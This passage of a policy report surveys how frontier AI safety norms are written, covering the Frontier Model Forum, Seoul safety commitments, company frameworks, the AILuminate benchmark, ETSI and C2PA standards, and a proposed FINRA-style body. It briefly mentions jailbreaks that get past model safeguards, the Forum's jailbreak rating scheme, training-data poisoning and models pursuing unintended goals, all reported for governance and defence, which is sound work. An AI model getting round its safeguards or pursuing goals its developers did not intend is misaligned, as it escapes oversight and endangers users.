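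It probably helped that they could build the guidance on NIST's AI 800-2, which covers much the same ground. An American text thus reached nine other members while it was still a draft and the centre behind it was losing directors. The network adds advice for outside evaluators, who often have less access to a model than its developer does.

Individual members have also published separately on questions that the joint text leaves open. Singapore's institute has written about testing a whole AI system, including the software around the model. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The network plans to agree on further practices, particularly for agents. Agreeing on those will be harder because members' methods for testing agents are still changing. AISI had to rebuild part of its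 own method weeks after the meeting in Seoul.

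## Industry forums and company pledges

The developers whose models the institutes test also write their own norms, alone or through industry bodies. They don't have to ask for access, and they usually know more about their models than an outside tester can. But a company can rewrite its own pledges. By June 2026, four of the six members of the main industry forum had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if a model came close to their danger limits.

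### How the Frontier Model Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director told a congressional committee in June 2026 that it still had these six members (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of working on safety, and intends to contribute. xAI is the only major American developer outside the Forum.

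The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, and it has a policy against lobbying. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists $3 million in income for the 2025 financial year. That is less than a third of the US institute's budget. Representatives of the member companies make up the Forum's board. The founders had promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the Forum's *Our mission* page lists only the director and the members' board. Outsiders can advise the Forum, but they don't seem to have a formal say.

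The Frontier Model Forum's staff and members work in four groups, on biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and frontier safety frameworks. The biology group, for instance, holds regular meetings where company staff and outside biosafety experts discuss threats, tests and safeguards. The Forum turns such discussions into short issue briefs and longer technical reports. Its *Publications* page lists 18 briefs and five reports up to the end of July 2026. The Forum manages a $12 million research fund, which the founding companies set up with philanthropic donors. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, which safety teams and regulators can use to test models.

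Most of the technical reports describe common practice. The Frontier Model Forum presents its report on testing for dangerous capabilities as an overview of the field rather than of any one company's method. The report describes what developers usually do without identifying which ones do it.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a more detailed document, a scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, here to get help with cyberattacks. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens the scheme to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. A common scale would help developers fix the most dangerous gaps first. But *Introducing the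 FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* calls version 1.0 preliminary, and the Forum is still checking whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. It is taking public comments until 21 December.

### Sharing information on threats

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons. The founding companies had given the Forum this task 20 months earlier. Defining what the members would share took about a year of work with their experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

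In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer "dual-use" prompts, which could come from an attacker or a defender. The Forum said the exchange had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but gave no example of a model that a company had changed. The agreement is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

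Members may share information most readily when their commercial interests align. A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese companies that trained models on the output of their models. This copying is a safety problem because the copy can inherit a model's abilities without its safeguards, and it also costs the original developers money.

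It is hard to show that the Forum has changed what its members do. All six have published a frontier safety framework that covers cyberattacks, but the same companies promised governments a framework at Seoul, only a day after the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta had joined. Members often seem to influence the Forum instead. For example, Anthropic published a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks in early July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*), about four months before the Forum's version. The Forum may still have helped by getting rivals to accept a common scheme. Executives from every member except Meta endorsed it in the announcement.

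### The promise at Seoul

Frontier safety frameworks are older than most of the Forum's work. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and these were the only three companies with frameworks when METR first compared them in August 2024.

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen developers agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting the thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

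The companies had less than nine months to publish their frameworks before the deadline of 10 February 2025. The March version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies, although xAI's was only a draft. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

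The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the companies more harshly. It found that ten of the sixteen had missed at least one part of the pledge, and it gave six of them an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-. The two counts are compatible because METR recorded whether a company had published a framework, while the Midas Project also checked the contents against the pledge.

The deadline seems to account for nearly all of the published frameworks. METR's December 2025 list had the same twelve as nine months earlier, including those of Magic and Nvidia, which had joined after Seoul. The companies that missed the deadline had still not published theirs.

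Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities between the Seoul text and a set of commitments by Chinese companies, although Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. As of mid-2026, however, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had still not published safety frameworks.

### How far the frameworks differ

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

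| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Measures to prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A policy on updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
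| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The companies agree most on elements that leave them free to decide what to do, and less on those that could stop a product. Only six companies have frameworks that set conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. A year and a half after the Seoul summit, the other 14 of the 20 signatories had not published a framework covering both halves of the promise they made there.

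Company frameworks can define the same element differently. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's "high" threshold compares the help a model gives a novice with that of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the harm with a baseline that excludes generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold, in the version METR studied, depends on whether a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background. Two companies could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks with risk management standards and finds that the frameworks often don't explain why a company chose a particular threshold.

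A formal standard could reduce these differences. INCITS, an American standards committee for information technology, has a project on managing the risks unique to frontier AI. Meserole cited it to Congress as part of the effort to standardise the frameworks. The project was still unfinished in May 2026.

### Weaker on pausing, stronger on detail

Companies revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* page lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from February 2026 or later. Frequent revision lets a company respond to new risks much faster than a standards committee could, but also makes it easy to remove a promise that has become inconvenient.

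In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its guarantee not to go ahead with AI development without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on testing before release.

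The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option of a pause, but only if several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. The Forum could not arrange this alone because it has no Chinese members.

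The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This matters more for its grades than for its finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing successive versions of the frameworks. Anthropic's own explanation also supports the finding.

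The frameworks became stronger in other ways. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, on models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and on risks from models it uses internally. Meta gave more detail on how it identifies risks, and Anthropic committed to outside audits. These changes make the frameworks more useful as guides to risk management, but a company can follow all the new provisions and still release the model.

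The frameworks have become more detailed, but developers have not become more open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose about their models, found that transparency had declined since the previous year. The index also added new indicators, so part of the decline may reflect a harder test.

### MLCommons and its safety benchmark

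MLCommons has a more varied membership than the Frontier Model Forum, with chipmakers, software companies and universities as well as AI developers. It was already known for MLPerf, a series of speed tests for AI hardware, when it announced a working group on AI safety in October 2023. It released a trial version of a benchmark in April 2024 and published the first full version, AILuminate, that December. The work took 14 months from announcement to publication, well under half the time SC 42 took for ISO/IEC 42001.

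AILuminate tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. It covers twelve categories of harm, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, hate, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. It uses about 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for the official test. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret, as NIST does with some of its test data.

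A group of other AI models then judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's written rules. MLCommons gives the system one of five grades based on its share of bad answers. A system is "excellent" if fewer than one answer in a thousand breaks the rules. The other grades compare the system with a reference built from small, openly available models. A system with less than half the reference's rate of bad answers is "very good", one with a similar rate is "good", and one with more than three times the rate is "poor". No system in the first published results was "excellent".

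The benchmark is more technically detailed than anything the Forum has published, because it specifies the questions, the scoring and the thresholds, but it covers a narrower problem. A model can refuse every harmful request in the test and still have the abilities that frontier safety frameworks are meant to catch, such as finding new ways to break into computers. The reference models also set a modest standard, so a "good" rating means only that a model is about as safe as a small open model.

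MLCommons has used its AILuminate benchmark to grade models from several large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But a published grade does not show that a company changed its model to improve its grade. AILuminate is also one of many competing benchmarks. For example, the Future of Life Institute compares models' safety performance using four other sources, two of them Stanford benchmarks.

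### What members can agree, and what nobody can enforce

The best argument for industry forums is that their members have the models and the people who understand them. ISO's committees have struggled to recruit such people, and AISI lost early access to some models for weeks. Forum members can also compare jailbreaks and attacks they would not want to publish. An open committee could hardly do this, because its drafts would make them public.

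The record suggests that even a small group of companies needs months at best to reach agreement, not the weeks supporters expect. The Forum published its first brief, on red teaming, three months after it was founded, and its jailbreak scheme took about four months from Anthropic's draft. The information-sharing agreement took much longer, even with only six signatories. Competition law is one reason for caution. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export rules, and an agreement among rivals to delay their products would presumably raise harder questions than an exchange of jailbreaks.

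The main argument against forums is that no outsider can make a company publish a norm or follow it. The Seoul commitments are a fairly clean test of this. Amazon and Microsoft had no published framework when they signed, and both had one by March 2025. The promise they kept required little of them, had a fixed deadline and was easy for anyone to check. Mistral made the same promise but had not published a full framework by June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Watchdogs gave it bad grades, but the pledge contained no penalty. Mistral told Axios that the index behind its grade penalises open models like its own, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair objection to the grade, but it does not explain why Mistral signed the pledge and then missed the deadline.

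The promise to halt was harder to keep because a company that stopped alone could lose customers and investors to one that did not. Thomas, a law student, argues that the problem is more competition than bad faith. He notes that the Forum lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight. Some of its members may want a stronger body, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a separate standards authority (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Legislators have also begun to make some commitments compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a failure like Mistral's would break the law for any company the bill covers.

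## ETSI and C2PA: drafts that began outside the standards committees

Established standards bodies can adopt drafts written by other organisations, though this doesn't always save time. In 2025 ETSI turned a British government code on AI security into a European standard in just over ten months, with almost no changes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, took its method for recording where an image came from to ISO. That text reached ISO's main ballot within about three months but was still unpublished in July 2026.

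### How ETSI approves a text

Companies mostly take part in ISO, CEN and CENELEC through national bodies, whereas ETSI lets companies, government departments and research organisations join directly. ETSI (2025) says that its business model and its relationship with national standards bodies differ from those of CEN and CENELEC.

ETSI can produce a technical specification more quickly than a European standard. Members of a technical committee write and approve the specification, and no country has to do anything afterwards. A European standard also needs a vote by the national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, which must then adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The requirements can be identical in both kinds of document, so the extra vote mainly adds authority and reach.

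### From a British code to a European standard

The text grew out of guidelines on secure AI development that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 with CISA, its American counterpart. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then drafted a code and consulted on it from 15 May to 9 August 2024. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* set out the plan at the start, with a voluntary code first and then a global technical standard based on it. The plan covered attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning their training data, but not attacks carried out with AI or wider questions of safety.

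NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a slide presentation, reports that 80% of the 123 consultation responses supported the approach and 11% opposed it. Industry was less keen than these figures suggest. techUK (2024) reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. The percentages seem to count each response once, so a trade association that speaks for many companies would count the same as a single firm.

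In response, DSIT added a principle to the draft on what should happen to a model and its data when the owner sells or retires them, and gave duties to "data custodians", who control access to the data. Respondents had mainly asked for more help applying the code, so DSIT also had an implementation guide written. The government had first planned to send the code to ETSI in September 2024, according to techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*. It published the code four months later, on 31 January 2025.

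DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. DSIT wrote it with a standards committee in mind, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards bodies do. On the day of publication, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) gave the number of the planned ETSI specification, TS 104 223, so ETSI's committee had evidently planned to take up the text before DSIT released it.

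ETSI completed the specification on 15 April 2025, 74 days after the code came out and 18 days ahead of schedule, according to the catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025). The provisions in ETSI's *TS 104 223* (2025) repeat those of the British code nearly word for word. The committee removed national details, changing "UK consumers" to "consumers". It also added ISO's definition of an AI system and explained how its terms relate to "providers" and "deployers" in the EU's AI Act.

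ETSI also listed 21 other documents as necessary for applying the specification, including frameworks from Google, Amazon and Cisco, and a 2023 trial version of OpenAI's safety framework.

The draft European standard then went to a combined public enquiry and national vote, which ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. Hall, who works at DSIT, describes in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* how the department gathered views with BSI and the AI Standards Hub, including at an online session on 6 November. The national bodies approved the text, and ETSI adopted it as EN 304 223 on the day the vote closed. ETSI published the standard the same month and announced it on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

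This time the committee moved all 21 documents to a list of background reading, which fixed the problem with OpenAI's framework. It also pointed readers to a separate specification on how to assess conformity. The provisions stayed the same. In April, ETSI had added two cross-references to the British text that appear to be swapped. The one on securing data points to the clause on supply chains, and the one on open-source models points to the clause on infrastructure. Both remain in ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), as does a stray mention of "the voluntary Code". The three-month enquiry seems to have given the text more authority but made few technical corrections.

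National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). Estonia had done so by the end of 2025, Slovenia followed in January 2026, and ISS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2026) records Serbia's adoption on 31 March. A text from a non-EU government became a national standard in countries inside and outside the EU. But national adoption is automatic once the vote has passed, so it doesn't show that any developer follows the standard.

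The standard also doesn't help a company comply with the AI Act the way EN 18286 does. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), doesn't link it to any EU directive or regulation. The Commission asked for a different cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, which is unfinished.

Counting from the announcement in May 2024, the specification took 11 months and the European standard, EN 304 223, took almost 19. EN 18286 took 38 months from the Commission's request. ETSI was faster partly because DSIT had held its consultation before ETSI's formal work began. The stakes were also lower, because EN 304 223 brings no presumption of conformity, and many of its provisions are too general to cause disputes. For example, developers must give confidential model weights "proportionate protections", but ETSI doesn't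 define "proportionate".

### Content Credentials at ISO

C2PA began in 2021 and is a Linux Foundation project. Its specification, Content Credentials, describes how to attach a signed record to a photo, video or sound file. A camera or image generator adds a digital signature and a "manifest", which records how the file was made. An editing program can then add its own manifest, which lists the changes and refers to the earlier one. A recipient can check whether the file has changed since the last signature and decide whether to trust the signer. The signature doesn't prove that the signer told the truth, and a picture without a record isn't necessarily fake.

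The coalition built the format from parts already familiar to standards bodies. C2PA (2025) lists a preference for existing standards among its main design goals. For example, the format uses the same kind of certificate that identifies websites, and an ISO format for storing extra data inside image files. C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. Even a tenth of that self-reported figure would be impressive compared with the low uptake that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported for most AI standards.

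ISO's project 22144 began on 28 October 2024, according to *Authenticity of information* (2025), a page from DIN, Germany's national standards body. By January 2025, ISO had put a full draft to its main ballot. The project belongs to ISO/TC 171/SC 2, which handles document formats such as PDF, rather than to the AI subcommittee, SC 42. Under ISO's fast track, a positive vote would have sent the draft straight to publication, according to ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*.

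In July 2026, 21 months after the project started, DIN showed no published standard and listed the project as ISO/CD 22144. "CD" stands for committee draft, an earlier stage than the ballot of January 2025. The catalogues do not give the ballot's result, but it seems more likely that national bodies rejected the draft or asked for large changes than that DIN never updated the label. The ballot should have ended in spring 2025, and a clear success would have led to publication soon afterwards.

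The project counts as delayed rather than dropped, because the committee has continued to build on it. A vote on a related draft for PDF files closed in August 2025, and ISO's *Authenticity of information* describes that draft as an extension of the format in ISO 22144. The PDF standard may therefore be delayed too.

Without the ballot comments, the causes of the delay are guesswork, but three seem plausible. One is the fast track itself, which skips the committee draft and the comments that countries would normally make on it. National experts who had played no part in C2PA would have had to judge a 165-page draft, about ten times as long as EN 304 223, in a single ballot. If many of them objected, the fast track would have saved very little time.

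C2PA also kept changing its specification, releasing version 2.3 in February 2026, more than a year after ISO's draft. ISO can publish an old version, which few implementers would want, or update its draft and ask countries to review it again.

The third is overlap with JPEG Trust, a framework for trust in media from the ISO and IEC subcommittee responsible for image formats. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025) came out in the same month as the ISO 22144 draft. A draft of the second edition has an annex on how JPEG Trust relates to Content Credentials, so the subcommittee evidently expected questions about this. Countries may have wanted the two to fit together before they approved the ISO 22144 draft. According to JPEG, the second edition finished its enquiry vote on 30 December 2025 and had reached the final approval stage by June 2026. ISO and IEC can evidently advance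 a provenance standard in reasonable time when it starts in one of their own committees.

The delay probably hurts ISO more than C2PA. Companies were already using the specification, and C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. Publication as an ISO standard would help mainly with governments, because WTO rules encourage them to build on international standards. The coalition may therefore have had little reason to make concessions that would break existing products.

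### Roberts and Ziosi: partners for the standards bodies

Roberts and Ziosi argue against standards committees taking over texts as detailed as C2PA's. A standard is usually the most detailed layer of regulation, where engineers fill in what a law leaves open. For advanced AI, they argue, even a standard needs technical specifications beneath it, and committees that work by international consensus are badly placed to write those. Governments already use standards bodies as "regulatory intermediaries" that supply expertise a rule-maker lacks. Roberts and Ziosi think standards bodies should in turn rely on institutes and consortia for the newest technical detail. This would also reduce "forum shopping", in which a company or government takes its proposal to whichever body is likely to favour it.

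The two handovers fit Roberts and Ziosi's argument quite well. ETSI quickly approved a short list of general security practices, while ISO got stuck on a long and exact technical format. With only one case on each side, though, this could easily be a coincidence.

The weakest premise is that someone can tell in advance which subjects are settled enough for a committee to standardise. The Content Credentials specification was still changing in 2024, although it looked settled because companies had spent years building products on it. A committee could wait a very long time for a technology to stop changing, but if it goes ahead sooner, it may standardise a version that is already out of date.

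Roberts and Ziosi also distinguish two kinds of standard, which helps explain who needs a formal one. Some standards let products work together, like a common railway gauge, and companies adopt these without much prompting. Others limit the harm that a company's products do to other people, and companies usually need a push from regulators, customers or the press to adopt them. Content Credentials is mostly the first kind, because a record is useless if other people's software can't read it, while AI security is mostly the second. So the backing of an established body probably matters more for the British code than for C2PA's specification, and most norms on frontier AI safety resemble the code in this respect.

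### Fort: three groups of countries

Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) is about which governments should work together. Fort argues that AI safety institutes are well placed to contribute because they have technical staff and government backing, already work with one another, and can bring together domestic companies and researchers. She rates three possible groups on responsiveness (how fast they could write and revise standards), legitimacy and expertise.

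| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, as in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

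Fort reasons that countries with similar values can agree on how much risk to accept, while rivals can at least agree on procedures that build trust. Standards that benefit from the widest possible use should go to the widest group. All three groups could work at once, with the institutes keeping their efforts consistent, so governments would not have to choose among them.

That last assumption is the weakest. Fort was writing in 2024, when it was reasonable to expect the institutes to share a stable focus on safety. The British and American institutes and their international network have since dropped "safety" from their names, and for weeks in 2026 the White House kept American models from Britain's institute. The institutes can hardly coordinate three sets of negotiations if they can't count on access to companies in each other's countries.

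Some of the ratings look doubtful too. The international network has nearly the same members as Fort's first group, with nine of the eleven Seoul signatories plus Kenya. It was not very responsive, taking 26 months to produce its first joint text, and that text sets no safety thresholds. Fort also assigns interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to the group she rates lowest on expertise, even though a NIST plan she cites lists it among the subjects that still need basic research.

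Fort has a stronger point about access. ISO and IEC earn money by selling standards, whereas institutes don't depend on such sales and can publish for free. The draft of ISO 22144 cost 132 Swiss francs. ETSI's standards are free to download, so the British code stayed free to read when it became a European standard.

### What a handover needs

Both texts were mature in that they were finished and published. The British code was also stable, because DSIT promised to update it to mirror ETSI's version, which left one text for everybody to follow. C2PA went on developing its own specification, so ISO was working from a copy of a text that kept changing. Whether a text's owner will let the standards body's version take over probably matters more than how many people use the text.

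Each text also had a sponsor inside the standards process. DSIT and NCSC stayed involved with the code through the vote, and the PDF Association's *TC171 SC2 US WG13 Content Provenance* describes an American group that supports ISO 22144. A sponsor can get a text onto a committee's agenda, and both texts got there quickly. The C2PA case suggests that a sponsor isn't enough to win a vote among countries that had no part in the drafting.

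Copyright's role in the delay is harder to judge. A standards body needs permission to edit and publish someone else's text, and ISO also needs permission to sell it. Permission was simple for ETSI because the British government owned its code and offered it. A coalition of companies has to get its members to agree, and may want to keep its own version free. ISO put the C2PA draft on sale, so the parties had presumably reached some agreement, and there is no sign that copyright caused the delay.

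Two cases can't establish which of these conditions are necessary. The texts differed in length, subject, legal setting and receiving body, and any of those differences could explain the results. If the ISO ballot did go badly, the cases give some reason to think that a finished text and an inside sponsor are not sufficient. Better evidence may come from NIST's zero drafts, which NIST is writing specifically to hand over. AISI's October 2026 practice list and MLCommons' benchmarks could provide further cases if anyone submits them.

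## The plan for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new body to write safety standards for frontier AI, instead of handing drafts to an existing one as the British government and C2PA did. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. A federal agency supervises FINRA, which can fine or expel firms. According to reports in September 2026, the AI body would start without government oversight, and its enforcement powers were still undefined. By early December, there was no sign that it had opened.

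### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means it writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates securities markets, oversees it. FINRA (2026) lists its tasks as writing rules, examining brokerage firms, enforcing its own rules and federal securities law, and registering the people who work for those firms.

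A broker has little choice about joining FINRA. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that expulsion can shut a firm out of the securities business. FINRA's examiners check how firms behave, and its enforcement staff can bring a case before FINRA's own hearing officers. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Industry fees cover the costs. FINRA has to file fee changes with the SEC, but they can take effect immediately, as one filed on 28 April 2026 did (SEC, 2026). FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it may spend them, so it has less reason to punish firms just to raise money.

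The SEC can also change or delete FINRA's rules. This control is much newer than self-regulation. In 1934 Congress let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves, while the SEC held reserve powers that one of its chairmen compared to a loaded shotgun behind the door. According to the Cato Institute, self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC far more say over rules and disciplinary cases.

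### How a federal plan became a private one

An executive order in June 2026 outlined a plan for the government and AI companies to design a voluntary system for reviewing new models before release. Around the same time, officials were using much more forceful methods. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, says that export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily and that OpenAI changed another at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive.

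So developers had some reason to want a more predictable arrangement. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June, and Google's copied FINRA's structure. Thomas himself had proposed a supervised self-regulatory body in April.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body supervised by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. The body would set the benchmarks used to classify models as frontier, and test those models before release. Government agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had been shown to work, submitting a model for testing could become a condition of releasing it in the United States.

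Accounts differ on when companies would submit models. Nguyen and colleagues write that it would be up to 30 days before release, while Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, writes that it would be at least 30 days before. A maximum would protect developers from long delays, and a minimum would guarantee testers a month to work.

The proposal drew unusually wide support. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, thought it better than direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, objected that it had no precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory testing. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the body's standards.

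Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and financial firms worried about cyberattacks would join AI companies in setting safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. By mid-September, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) described the Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official, so the plan may have changed over the summer.

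The plan then stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The companies continued without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been talking before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Meta apparently opposed the idea. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump to reject it.

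On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

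Five days later at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

The signatories promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff responsible for this enough power to act. They also agreed to outside assessments and to an independent committee of each company's board to review progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Zuckerberg called it a start. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*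 reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

In early December, the Standards Authority still had time to meet its target, which ran into 2027. Hassabis had wanted a working body before the end of 2026, which now looks out of reach. The Joint Commitment cannot count as adopted until a signatory shows that it has acted on the commitment, for example by publishing an audit.

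### What the companies' version would lack

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with the plan that the companies were reportedly pursuing in September.

| Part | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Practically unavoidable for most brokers | Voluntary, later a condition of US release | No duty to join |
| Money | Industry fees | Mostly from industry | Not reported |
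| Checks | Examinations by FINRA's staff | Tests before release | Outside auditors certified by the body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once testing is mandatory | Not set out |
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |

The companies' plan would have industry experts help write the rules, which is the part of FINRA's model that suits the companies best. It leaves out compulsory membership and SEC oversight, which make it hard for brokers to ignore FINRA rules they dislike, so a developer that disagreed with the Standards Authority could presumably leave.

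A voluntary body can still have some influence if other people rely on its certificates. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article published by George Washington University Law School, argues that private bodies can impose real sanctions through membership, certification and access to markets. Federal agencies could help by favouring certified products in their purchasing. Thomas similarly suggests that, as a first step, the government buy only from developers that meet standards it has approved. This would also give the government a say over the standards, which the companies' current plan does not.

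### Five design questions, and who should pay

Nguyen and colleagues wrote when a federal supervisor still seemed likely. They thought a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but raised five problems that the proposals had not resolved.

The first concern is independence. The plan compares developers who fund their own evaluators with the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to grade their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's main protection is a board with more public members than industry members. But public members can acquire new interests while they serve, so the board may not keep an independent majority.

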